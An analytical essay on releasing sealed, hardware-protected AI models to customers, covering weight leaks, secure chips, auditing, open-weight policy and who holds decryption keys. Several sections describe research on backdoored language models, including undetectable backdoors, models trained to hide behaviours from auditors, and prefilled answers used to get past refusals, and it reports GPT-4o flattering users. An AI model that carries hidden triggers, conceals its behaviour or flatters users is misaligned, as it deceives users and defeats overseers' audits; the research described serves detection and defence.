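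Even imperfect hardware protection would probably have stopped both leaks. If Mistral had encrypted the weights and released the key only to approved machines, its customer's employee would have had no usable weights to post. Someone who shares a file out of enthusiasm is unlikely to spend weeks attaching equipment to a memory module. Physical attacks on secure chips are therefore a reason to doubt that the hardware would stop a determined customer, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would stop a careless employee, the kind of leaker in both cases.

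Such protection would have defeated much of the purpose of releasing LLaMA, though, because the Stanford group needed to retrain the model, and a researcher studying how it worked would have needed to examine its internals.

### Models inside phones and browsers

Companies also distribute small closed models to the public. Google includes Gemini Nano in some Android phones and in its Chrome browser, and Apple builds a language model with about 3 billion weights into recent iPhones. Google's 2023 technical report on Gemini described versions of Nano with 1.8 and 3.25 billion weights, with each weight stored in half a byte. The larger version would take up about 1.6 gigabytes, far too much for a typical phone's secure area, so most of it has to run in ordinary memory.

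Keeping these files secret has proved difficult. Chrome downloads Gemini Nano to the user's disk, and in 2024 people copied the weights out of test versions of the browser and posted them on Hugging Face. Google's terms of use still apply to those copies.

Earlier research found the same weakness in phone apps. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) identified 1,468 apps that used machine learning among 46,753 popular ones in the US and China. Of these, 41% left their models entirely unprotected. The researchers also tested apps that did protect or encrypt their models, and extracted the models from 66% of them with fairly simple methods. An app has to decrypt a model before using it, so someone who controls the phone can copy it then. Most of these models did narrow jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards, and phones have changed since 2021. The figures show how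 often app makers left models exposed, but they are weak evidence of how well a company could protect one if it tried hard.

### A few partners or millions of users

These cases differ most in who holds the machine and how many people the developer has to trust.

| Model | Who holds or runs the machine | What protects the weights | Publicly known leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 at Los Alamos | A government laboratory | Guarded premises, an isolated network, vetted users | None |
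| OpenAI's models on classified military networks | Cleared cloud sites | Secure premises, cleared staff, contract | None |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Customer or hosting company, with Google managing the system | Encrypted memory, attestation, shutdown on intrusion | None |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers | Vetting and a research licence | On 4chan within about a week |
| Mistral's early-access model, 2024 | Selected customers | The customer's word, and a watermark | Posted by a customer's employee |
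| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Anyone with a suitable computer | Terms of use | Copies posted in 2024 |

The absence of leaks in the first three rows is encouraging but weak evidence, because the deployments are recent, two of them involve secretive institutions, and a spy who obtained the weights would have no reason to publish them.

The more machines a model runs on, the more secure each one has to be. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance that its model leaks while it is still valuable, and that the risks are independent. If ten partners host the model, each can have about a 0.1% chance of leaking it. If it runs on ten million phones, each phone can have only about a one-in-a-billion chance, a level of security no developer could verify.

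Treating phones as independent is optimistic, because phones of the same model share a design and an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. The attacker can choose the weakest device the developer supports, buy several, and ruin a few while practising. A developer that ships to the public therefore needs every supported device to resist the most capable attacker who tries. Partners' servers may also share a weakness, but fewer people can reach them.

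Phone buyers are also harder to hold accountable than institutions. A bank or a government laboratory has signed a contract, can discipline its staff, and would lose the service and perhaps face a lawsuit if the weights appeared online. A phone's buyer may have paid cash or sold the phone, or may live in a country where the developer has no practical way to sue. Even if the developer used a fingerprint to trace a leak to one phone, it might never find the person who copied the model.

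The first arrangement can become more like the second as sales grow. OpenAI dealt with one laboratory and could send its own staff. Google aims Gemini at governments and regulated businesses generally, and Dell charges by the server, which suits ordinary sales better than individual vetting. As the number of sites grows, Google will know less about each one and will have to depend more on the chips.

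The harm a leak would do matters as much as its likelihood. Google can risk putting Gemini Nano on machines it does not control because a model that small is cheap to replace and much less capable than the flagship Gemini model. The copies of Nano on Hugging Face do not give a competitor the flagship, but a file taken from one of Google's air-gapped servers would.

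## What the recipient of an unreadable model gives up

A hospital that runs a sealed model gets roughly what a closed API would give it, but keeps its prompts on its own premises. Compared with a hospital that has open weights, it gives up a good deal, and more as the protection improves. It cannot look inside the model, let researchers check claims about how the model works, change the model freely, or be sure of still having it next year.

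### Research and adaptation

*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French computer science institute Inria, describes the sort of study that needs readable weights. The researchers examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights that had a harmless backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. When a prompt contained a certain sequence of tokens, the models continued English text in French or German. The researchers separated the models' internal activity into features and found some that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Switching off certain features suppressed the foreign text, and switching on others could produce it without the trigger. The features that detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour.

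Interpretability research involves reading and changing numbers inside the running model, which a sealed model does not allow. Researchers could still study the model's answers, and a sealed copy is better for this than an API because the developer cannot quietly replace it with a new version. Another laboratory could repeat the experiment on the same version only if the developer agreed to supply it.

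The holder of open weights can round them to lower precision so the model fits on a smaller server, move the model to another manufacturer's chips, or retrain it without asking anyone. A hospital poisons unit whose sealed model refused legitimate questions about toxic chemicals would have to ask the developer to change it.

### What the customer cannot check

Hiding a model from its user also hides anything its maker put in it. This matters even if the developer is honest, because a rogue employee or a supplier of training data could plant a backdoor without the company knowing.

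Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models. The scanner prompts the model to repeat pieces of its training data, because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. It then tests suspicious phrases for signs of a real trigger, which tends to hold the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt and to make its answer unusually predictable. The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of one often works. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms. But the scanner needs the model's files, so a customer could not run it on a sealed model or on one available only through an API.

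A recipient who has the files may still fail to find a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. The paper's own scoring method ranked that text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. This was a hard case because the trigger was a manner of speaking rather than a fixed phrase. Microsoft recommends its scanner as only one of several defences.

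### Backdoors that nobody can detect

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that hires a consultancy to build a model for judging loan applications. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the consultancy has planted a backdoor that guarantees approval after slight changes to an applicant's details, such as their salary or address, and it sells applicants this guaranteed approval.

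Whether the bank can find the backdoor depends on its access to the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defined three kinds of undetectability. Two of these are black-box, where no efficient test can find the backdoor by querying the model, and white-box, where no efficient test can find it even with a complete description of the model. As Kalavasis and colleagues explain, the 2022 paper showed that someone could plant the black-box kind in any deep learning model, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Without the secret, nobody could feasibly find even one input on which the altered model behaved differently from the original.

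That older result is more relevant to encrypted weights on secure chips, because it does not depend on iO and the customer can only query the model. A backdoor triggered by a password is easy to spot in readable code, but even one this crude can become undetectable when the customer cannot read the code.

The 2022 paper's white-box results covered only a few restricted kinds of network. Kalavasis and colleagues extended them to neural networks in general, provided that the maker obfuscates the network before releasing it. The bank could then examine the network's architecture and all its weights and still be unable to tell whether it contained a backdoor. An honest consultancy could not use anything in the file to prove that it hadn't planted one.

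The proof assumes that iO exists, along with one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. It also assumes that honest makers obfuscate their models in the same way, since otherwise an obfuscated model would stand out. For language models, the paper further assumes a method for hiding a secret signal in an ordinary-looking prompt so that the model can recover it, but does not build one. The paper also proves that someone who sees triggered inputs to a classifier cannot use them to make new ones, but leaves this question open for language models.

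The result has little bearing on models in use today. The paper reports no experiments and calls its constructions "purely theoretical", and no one can yet run iO on anything close to a language model. In July, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) judged in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the constructions "remain far from practical". The result is not evidence that any company has planted a backdoor, or that backdoors in ordinary open-weight models are undetectable.

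Even a recipient who can read a model's weights may be unable to tell whether it contains a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a trainer can plant backdoors in a certain class of unobfuscated networks so that no test can reliably tell the altered networks from honest ones, however much computing power it uses. The class is narrow. For example, the first layer must be a fixed random matrix, which is not how today's language models are built.

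*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses iO to show that no efficient defence against backdoors works for all reasonably sized programs, even when the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. It also shows that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. The models that are hardest to copy from their answers may therefore also be the hardest to defend.

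*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it, under certain assumptions about the real-world data the model is meant to describe. It would be risky to rely on these assumptions for a general-purpose language model, which handles many unrelated kinds of question.

### Looking inside a disguised network

Some forms of protection disguise a model's internals without fully hiding them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) studied whether researchers could still work out how such a model functions. They secretly reshuffled the numbers that the tokenizer assigns to tokens, then trained a version of GPT-2-small (124 million weights). The reshuffling was meant to hide users' prompts from the server running the model, so the study is only indirect evidence about hiding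 a model from its holder.

The researchers compared the disguised model with the standard one on a single task, using eight prompts. Given "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the model should answer "Mary". They measured how much each part of the network contributed to the right answer. They also swapped internal values between a run that gave the right answer and one that did not, to see which values mattered.

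No method failed outright, but the more detailed ones gave less clear results. Information about the names still moved through the network along much the same path, though the signal was more spread out and later layers contributed more. Tests of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, were harder to interpret. Two heads that clearly helped the standard model no longer had a consistent effect.

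The paper is inconsistent about how much was lost. Its abstract describes one method, which traces the answer back to parts of the network, as too noisy to reconstruct users' prompts. According to the results section, the same method showed no difference between the two models at the level of layers and heads. The disguised model was trained separately and on different text, so some of the differences between the models may not come from the disguise.

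Florencio and Barton say that accuracy was unaffected, but they give no score for the disguised model. They used the standard model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, to decide when to stop training. That score was 29.55%, and guessing would get 25%, so matching it would be weak evidence that accuracy was unaffected.

The study suggests that a light disguise may leave enough structure for a rough inspection. But attackers used similar structure to rebuild the weights in the split schemes described earlier. If a customer can learn a lot about a model through its disguise, they may also be able to learn what the developer wants to hide.

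### Auditing the model before sealing it

The developer could first let an independent auditor examine the readable model, but the evidence on how well this would work is mixed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to admit to it. They then had an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each model. The agent could make ten guesses, and the researchers counted a run as a success if any was right.

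| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that starts the target's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Even with the best tool, the agent missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of runs. With that tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training the model on documents describing it, but the tool helped much less when they had trained the model on examples. A stronger agent or a skilled human team might do better, but a backdoor with a secret trigger could be harder to find because, unlike some of these behaviours, it would not show up in ordinary conversation.

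In the scenario that Kalavasis and colleagues describe, the tampering happens after training and before obfuscation, so an auditor who checked only the trained model would miss it. The auditor would have to watch the obfuscation or do it themselves, and repeat the work for every new version.

A good audit partly makes up for the customer's inability to inspect the model, but it does not help researchers who want to study the model later or a customer who wants to change it.

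### Checking that the audited model is the one running

Attestation can let the customer check that the model on their machine is the one the auditor examined. The auditor would publish a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The approved software would hash the weights after decrypting them and include the result in the chip's signed statement. The customer could then compare the two hashes without seeing the weights.

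Physical attacks on secure chips are less worrying here, because the customer now does the checking and has the machine on its own premises. The customer would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever supplied the server. Attestation also cannot improve the audit, since the codes will match even if the auditor missed a backdoor.

Publishing the serving code, the software that loads and runs the model, would let the customer check that it does not send prompts to the developer or contain a hidden password routine. The customer would also need to confirm that the published code produces the program that the chip measured. These checks would catch many crude backdoors. But Microsoft distinguishes tampering with code from poisoning a model, which puts the harmful behaviour in the weights, and reading the serving code would not reveal that kind of backdoor. Open code would also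 make it easier for a dishonest customer to look for bugs that expose the weights.

### Inspectors with deeper access

An auditor who can only send prompts has the same access as a customer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit does need more.

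The AuditBench results do not settle how much access to a model's internals helps. Tools that read or changed the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but overall they did worse than the best tools that used only prompts. Part of the problem was that the agent, as Sheshadri and colleagues found, sometimes neglected a tool or could not separate useful signals from noise. Human specialists might therefore get more from the same access.

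The best prompting tools also needed more control than a chat window allows, such as choosing the first words of the model's answer. A developer could offer that control without revealing the weights, but might hesitate to give it to every customer, because choosing those words can also help someone get past the model's refusals. Limiting this access to accredited inspectors would be a natural compromise.

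Letting inspectors see inside the model is riskier, because the numbers entering and leaving a layer can reveal its weights. The matrix in the earlier example had the columns (2, 4) and (1, 3). The input (1, 0) produces (2, 1), and the input (0, 1) produces (4, 3), so two observations are enough to recover all four weights. Recovering a matrix that takes 4,096 numbers as input takes 4,096 independent observations. Each token in a prompt provides one, so a single long prompt could in principle be enough.

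Inspectors could work in a guarded room at the developer's offices, or run approved tools inside protected hardware and receive only summaries. Microsoft's scanner might suit the second option, because it only has to run the model and returns a short list of suspected triggers. Researchers could submit their own experiments this way, which would restore some of the research that sealing prevents. But someone would have to approve each tool, and the public would rely on a few inspectors, whereas an open-weight model can have thousands of independent critics.

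### Fine-tuning by permission

Fine-tuning inside the protected environment described earlier would meet many customers' needs. But the developer could reject the fine-tuned model, and a hospital still could not round the weights to fit the model on a smaller server or move it to unapproved chips.

Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. Microsoft cites Anthropic research in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors that researchers had planted. Fine-tuning would also make the audit out of date, because the new weights would have a different code and might behave differently. An auditor could approve the training software, but someone would still have to test each new version.

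The hospital would also have stored the results of its own training in a file it could not open. If its access ended, it would keep the records it had used for training but lose the adapted model.

### Keeping the model

None of these measures guarantees that a customer can keep using the model. The developer might raise its prices, go out of business, or stop supporting an old version. Any scheme that guaranteed continued use would weaken the developer's power to end access.

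A contract could reduce the problem by committing the developer to several years of renewals and long notice before withdrawing a model. An independent custodian could also run the key broker and agree to keep renewing a hospital's licence if the developer went bankrupt, while still being able to cut off customers that misused the model. But the custodian would offer little protection from the developer if it had to follow the developer's orders, and it might keep a dangerous model running if it could overrule them.

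The customer can also prepare for losing access. Switching models can take months, as it did for the US Defense Department, so a hospital could keep an open-weight model installed as a fallback. It would have to test and maintain both models, and accept worse answers whenever it used the fallback.

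## Where researchers and policymakers stand

Most public debate about releasing AI models concerns closed APIs and open weights. Few researchers have taken a position on sealed models that run on customers' machines, and no government or regulator appears to have taken a position on releasing obfuscated models. But the existing debate shows what each side would want from a third option, and laws written with APIs and open weights in mind would also apply to sealed models.

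### Keeping capable models on controlled servers

The strongest practical argument for keeping models on controlled servers is that developers can reverse their mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month. They add that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

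A renewable licence would also let the developer of a sealed model withdraw a faulty version, but the developer would have to rely on customers to report the fault.

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND, a US research organisation, recommends that developers use confidential computing to protect weights while a model is running, keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, and reduce the number of people with access. Muffett reproduces the list in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*. Advocates of secure chips can cite the recommendation on confidential computing, but putting a sealed copy in every hospital would conflict with the advice to limit the number of systems holding the weights. RAND's support for confidential computing therefore applies much more clearly to protected hardware in the developer's own data centre than to shipping weights to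 customers.

Muffett thinks it is futile to try to distribute models without releasing usable weights. He compares weights to the source code of Unix, an operating system that AT&T licensed to universities under strict terms in the 1970s and 1980s. People copied the code anyway, and the free system Linux eventually displaced most versions of Unix. He concludes that companies should compete by giving their work away and improving it faster than anyone else.

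The comparison weakens the case for secrecy less than he suggests. By his own dates, Linux took about 20 years to become a credible replacement for Unix, far longer than an AI developer needs to profit from one model. Linux also won as a rival product, so protecting AT&T's code better would not have saved Unix. The comparison doesn't address safety either, because a leaked operating system did not help anyone build a weapon.

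Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues against open weights on commercial grounds. He calls them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in more capable models, and he predicts that if they become dominant, the state will end up providing AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that both claims rest on a misunderstanding of how markets create value.

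Investment has so far survived competition from open models, but that competition has only recently become strong. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They did not think this was true of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. If Ball is right, the damage to investment may not be visible yet.

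### Running closed models on customers' machines

Most advocates of protected local deployment are designing or selling it. They include the researchers behind the semi-open design and companies such as OPAQUE and Nvidia. Their best argument is that customers who cannot use a closed API will otherwise turn to open weights, which have weaker safeguards.

Casper and colleagues briefly discuss the idea in a long paper on open-weight risks. They call tying a model to specific hardware "hardware locking", and say that the need for specialised secure chips is a significant barrier, perhaps a prohibitive one for smaller developers. They also consider releasing a homomorphically encrypted model, but existing systems can practically handle only tens of millions of weights, and an 8-billion-weight model is at least 80 times as large. They conclude that both methods could help with safety only in niche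 applications.

That judgement is compatible with the growing sales of on-premises Gemini and Claude. Those products serve banks and governments that want privacy. Few such customers were likely to misuse a model, so the products could sell well and still prevent little harm.

Casper and colleagues also have a different purpose, treating hardware locking and encryption as temporary stages before a full open release, during which a developer could watch for unexpected uses and adjust its plans. Sealed copies suit this purpose poorly unless they send information back to the developer, which air-gapped copies cannot do. The developer would also want to see what happens when people try to remove the safeguards, because they will be free to do so after the release. Casper and colleagues make this point about fine-tuning through an API. A developer using it as a trial for open release would typically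 leave the training data unrestricted to observe realistic misuse. A sealed product that rejects harmful fine-tuning would prevent the developer from observing that misuse.

### Open weights for competition, research and independence

Defenders of open weights stress what others can build with them. An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a leading model from scratch, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed models. They can instead adapt an open model to local languages and laws.

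American companies make a similar case from experience. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, describes a congressional report from November on three of them. Airbnb told investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A sealed model could meet some of Airbnb's needs if the developer allowed fine-tuning. It would be much less useful to Anysphere, whose product would stop working if a potential competitor didn't renew the licence.

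Through an API, US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* attributes the low prices to competition between hosting companies, since anyone with servers can offer an open model and charge little more than the cost of computing. Sealing a model prevents this competition because every host needs keys from the same developer. A hospital that runs a sealed model on its own server pays for the hardware and whatever the developer charges for the licence.

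The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose work on open-weight risks is often critical, accepts much of this. It lists private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks and having to pay only for computing to run them among the benefits of open models, and says they give users a dependable base that providers cannot change.

Independence is the hardest of these benefits to assess because it depends on whom the user wants to be independent of. According to Uren, 60% of US token requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models in August 2026, and most of those models were Chinese. The congressional report calls this a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Yet a company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep it whatever the Chinese government does, although it relies on Chinese developers for the next version. A foreign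 bank running a sealed American model relies on an American company for both the current version and the next.

The Manhattan Institute proposes that Congress give AI companies the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, the companies would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, and that few models may meet all these conditions. Sealing might suit models that don't meet them, since it could let customers run a model locally even if it was too dangerous or valuable to publish.

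### Managing the risks of open weights

Casper and colleagues expect a good future to include both open and closed models, and they want better ways to make open ones safer. They recommend filtering training data, testing models against deliberate tampering before release, releasing them in stages and tracing modified versions afterwards. They also write that publishing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, while withholding the weights of others might concentrate power or hinder science.

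Developers document little of this work. Casper and colleagues looked at the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned curating training data for safety, some in no more than three sentences. Only the gpt-oss report covered tests against tampering. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods for tracing copies. Developers may do more than they report, but Casper and colleagues note that companies have little incentive to invest in such safeguards.

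Other writers would use regulation to create the incentive. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, combine technical safeguards with new standards and with preparations by society for the harm these don't prevent.

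The available safeguards are weak, since every open-weight model in the TamperBench tests was vulnerable to at least one kind of tampering. But this approach has an advantage over sealing because it deals with models that people already have. DoorDash, a delivery company that uses Kimi, told the congressional investigators that it treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping guardrails. A company can take precautions like these with any model, even without the developer's cooperation.

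### What US policy covers

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published the main US government study of open weights, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA recommended monitoring for risks without restricting the weights of models then available. It emphasised the benefits of open weights for small companies, researchers and non-profits, and thought the evidence too thin to justify restrictions. It said that measuring the extra risk from open weights would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of the models' abilities (Nextgov, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024). NTIA also admitted that it could offer relatively little insight into future models.

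Those future models now exist. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129. NTIA's reasoning may still hold, but NTIA reviewed evidence about much weaker systems.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control the export of closed weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, published a rule that covered advanced chips and the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" but excluded models with published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that this exclusion defeated the rule's purpose, because most open development stayed outside the controls.

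The rule would presumably have treated a sealed copy of a sufficiently advanced model, distributed for local use, as closed, because a developer that encrypts its weights has not published them, even if anyone can download the file. Sending that copy abroad could have required a licence, though anyone could have exported a comparable open model freely.

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration began rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The rule was due to take effect two days later, so companies never had to comply with it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised a replacement but gave no timetable and did not describe its contents.

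A year later, on 12 June 2026, the same department went further and told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer. Placing the weights on a server abroad looks much more like an export, even if the server's owner cannot read them.

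Officials have otherwise been more lenient with open models. In August the White House planned a voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt lower-cost open ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). In November it was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the aim was to discourage use of these models without new restrictions, and it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

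US policy may change again in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrat Lori Trahan is reworking a bill on advanced AI to expand incident reporting. A business group wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The government could enforce a halt on a sealed model within one renewal period, but the power would be almost useless against an open model.

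Tighter chip controls could also help developers who want to seal models. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The requirement is meant to prevent smuggling, but a key broker could check the same location evidence before releasing a model to a server abroad.

### Could a sealed model count as open in Europe?

Article 53(2) of the EU's AI Act exempts providers of some open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify, a provider must use a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the parameters, including the weights, along with information about the architecture and how to use the model.

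A model encrypted for secure chips would meet neither condition, because the public cannot read the weights and the recipient cannot modify them freely. The developer of a perfectly obfuscated file would have a slightly better argument, since it could claim that the numbers in the file are the model's parameters and that everyone can see them. The licence condition would still be a problem, because permission to modify a program means little if nobody can understand it well enough to change it. Neither the European Commission nor a court appears to have ruled on the point.

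Whether a sealed model counts as open under Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act hardly matters for the most capable models, because the article's exemption excludes those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for the open Kimi K2.5 and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for the closed GPT-5. If these estimates are right, Kimi K2.5 falls below the threshold and GPT-5 well above it, so GPT-5's developer would gain nothing under the exemption by arguing that a sealed version was open.

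Sealing could still make another part of the Act easier to comply with. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer cannot recall published weights, but it can withdraw a sealed model by not renewing the licence. European law gives no credit for this, the main regulatory advantage of sealing. *Beyond the Binary*, which rejects a simple division between open and closed models, says current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks of open-weight models. The Act's exemption also has a gap for models whose weights are not released, because it does not distinguish a model on a customer's premises from one behind an API.

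### How long protection has to last

Commercial secrecy and safety depend on how soon an open model catches up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how long that takes. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's figures for hacking and other cyber skills.

| Estimate | Published | How far open models trail closed ones |
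|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber skills | 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, judging furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The four-month average may make a closed model's lead look shorter than it is. Epoch put the average gap at 8 points and compared it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed that score in April 2026, also more than eight months later, although the uncertainty in both scores is larger than the difference between them.

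Developers may also tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from companies that host open models badly. Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable guide to how long a leading closed model stays ahead.

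For a business, that range limits how long secrecy is worth paying for. If a model leaks three months after release and an open model would have matched it after six, the developer loses about three months of its lead. It loses somewhat more if competitors learn how it built the model, or if customers prefer the leaked model to an open one with similar scores. Still, keeping the weights secret for a year would protect most of the commercial value.

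The same range makes long contracts less attractive to customers, because an isolated site that cannot get regular updates may soon be guarding a model no better than a free one. OpenAI's o3, the model on the supercomputer at Los Alamos, scores 147 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, scored 148 when it came out in January 2026, the month Vox visited the laboratory.

A secret is also much easier to keep for a short time. Suppose 100 sites host a model and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any month. The chance of at least one leak is about 33% over four months, 55% over eight months and 99.8% over five years. A developer who needs secrecy for only a few months, rather than years, could perhaps accept the vulnerability of today's chips to physical attacks, at least with carefully chosen customers.

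Dangerous capabilities need to be assessed separately, because keeping a model on protected hardware achieves little if open models already have the same dangerous skill. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open model, had used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

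If open models do not yet have a dangerous capability but soon will, keeping a more capable model's weights secret gives defenders a head start. Six months could be enough to find and fix many software flaws, but AISI warns that this head start is shrinking. A head start is much less useful against biological weapons, because developing and stockpiling a vaccine can take years.

The gap could also be much longer for a particular dangerous skill than for general ability. Open-weight developers might filter the relevant material out of their training data, or governments might stop them from publishing their most capable models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover open weights, and that Washington seemed set to blacklist some Chinese technology companies. The better such measures worked, the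 more harm a leak of a sealed model would do, and the longer the seal would have to hold. Seals are therefore best suited to commercially valuable models that are not especially dangerous. If a model's leak could cause mass casualties, the length of time its seal might have to hold is a reason to keep it on controlled servers instead.

### Who would hold the keys

A sealed model gives lasting power to whoever decides which machines may run it. In most current designs, this is the developer. The developer knows the model best and can react quickly when someone finds a flaw, but it may have commercial reasons to cut a customer off.

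A government can still restrict access to a sealed model if the developer holds the keys. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, companies that had built the models into their products faced interruptions after the June order, even if their American staff alone would not have raised the issue. A sealed copy with a monthly licence might have kept working for a few weeks. After that, Anthropic could not lawfully have renewed a foreign customer's licence without government permission. It would also have had trouble serving American customers, because a developer knows even less about who is using a model on a customer's own hardware.

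Advocates of state control can reply that a government answerable to voters should decide whether to withdraw a dangerous model, but the June order does little to support that view. The Harvard Law Review essay describes a secret letter, issued without warning, that effectively withdrew a technology around the world. Foreign customers had no vote and no obvious way to appeal. A hospital in another country might reasonably prefer a weaker open model that no government could switch off.

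An independent custodian could follow published rules, give notice before cutting off a customer and hear appeals, with an exception for emergencies. But it would have offices and staff in some country, whose government could give it orders too. Nobody has yet set up such a body for commercial models or settled who would pay for it.

Splitting the key is another possibility. Cryptographers can divide a secret among several holders so that any group of a chosen size can use it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. If three holders each have a share and any two can renew a licence, no single holder can end a customer's access or keep a withdrawn model running. The holders might be the developer, an independent custodian and a regulator in the customer's country.

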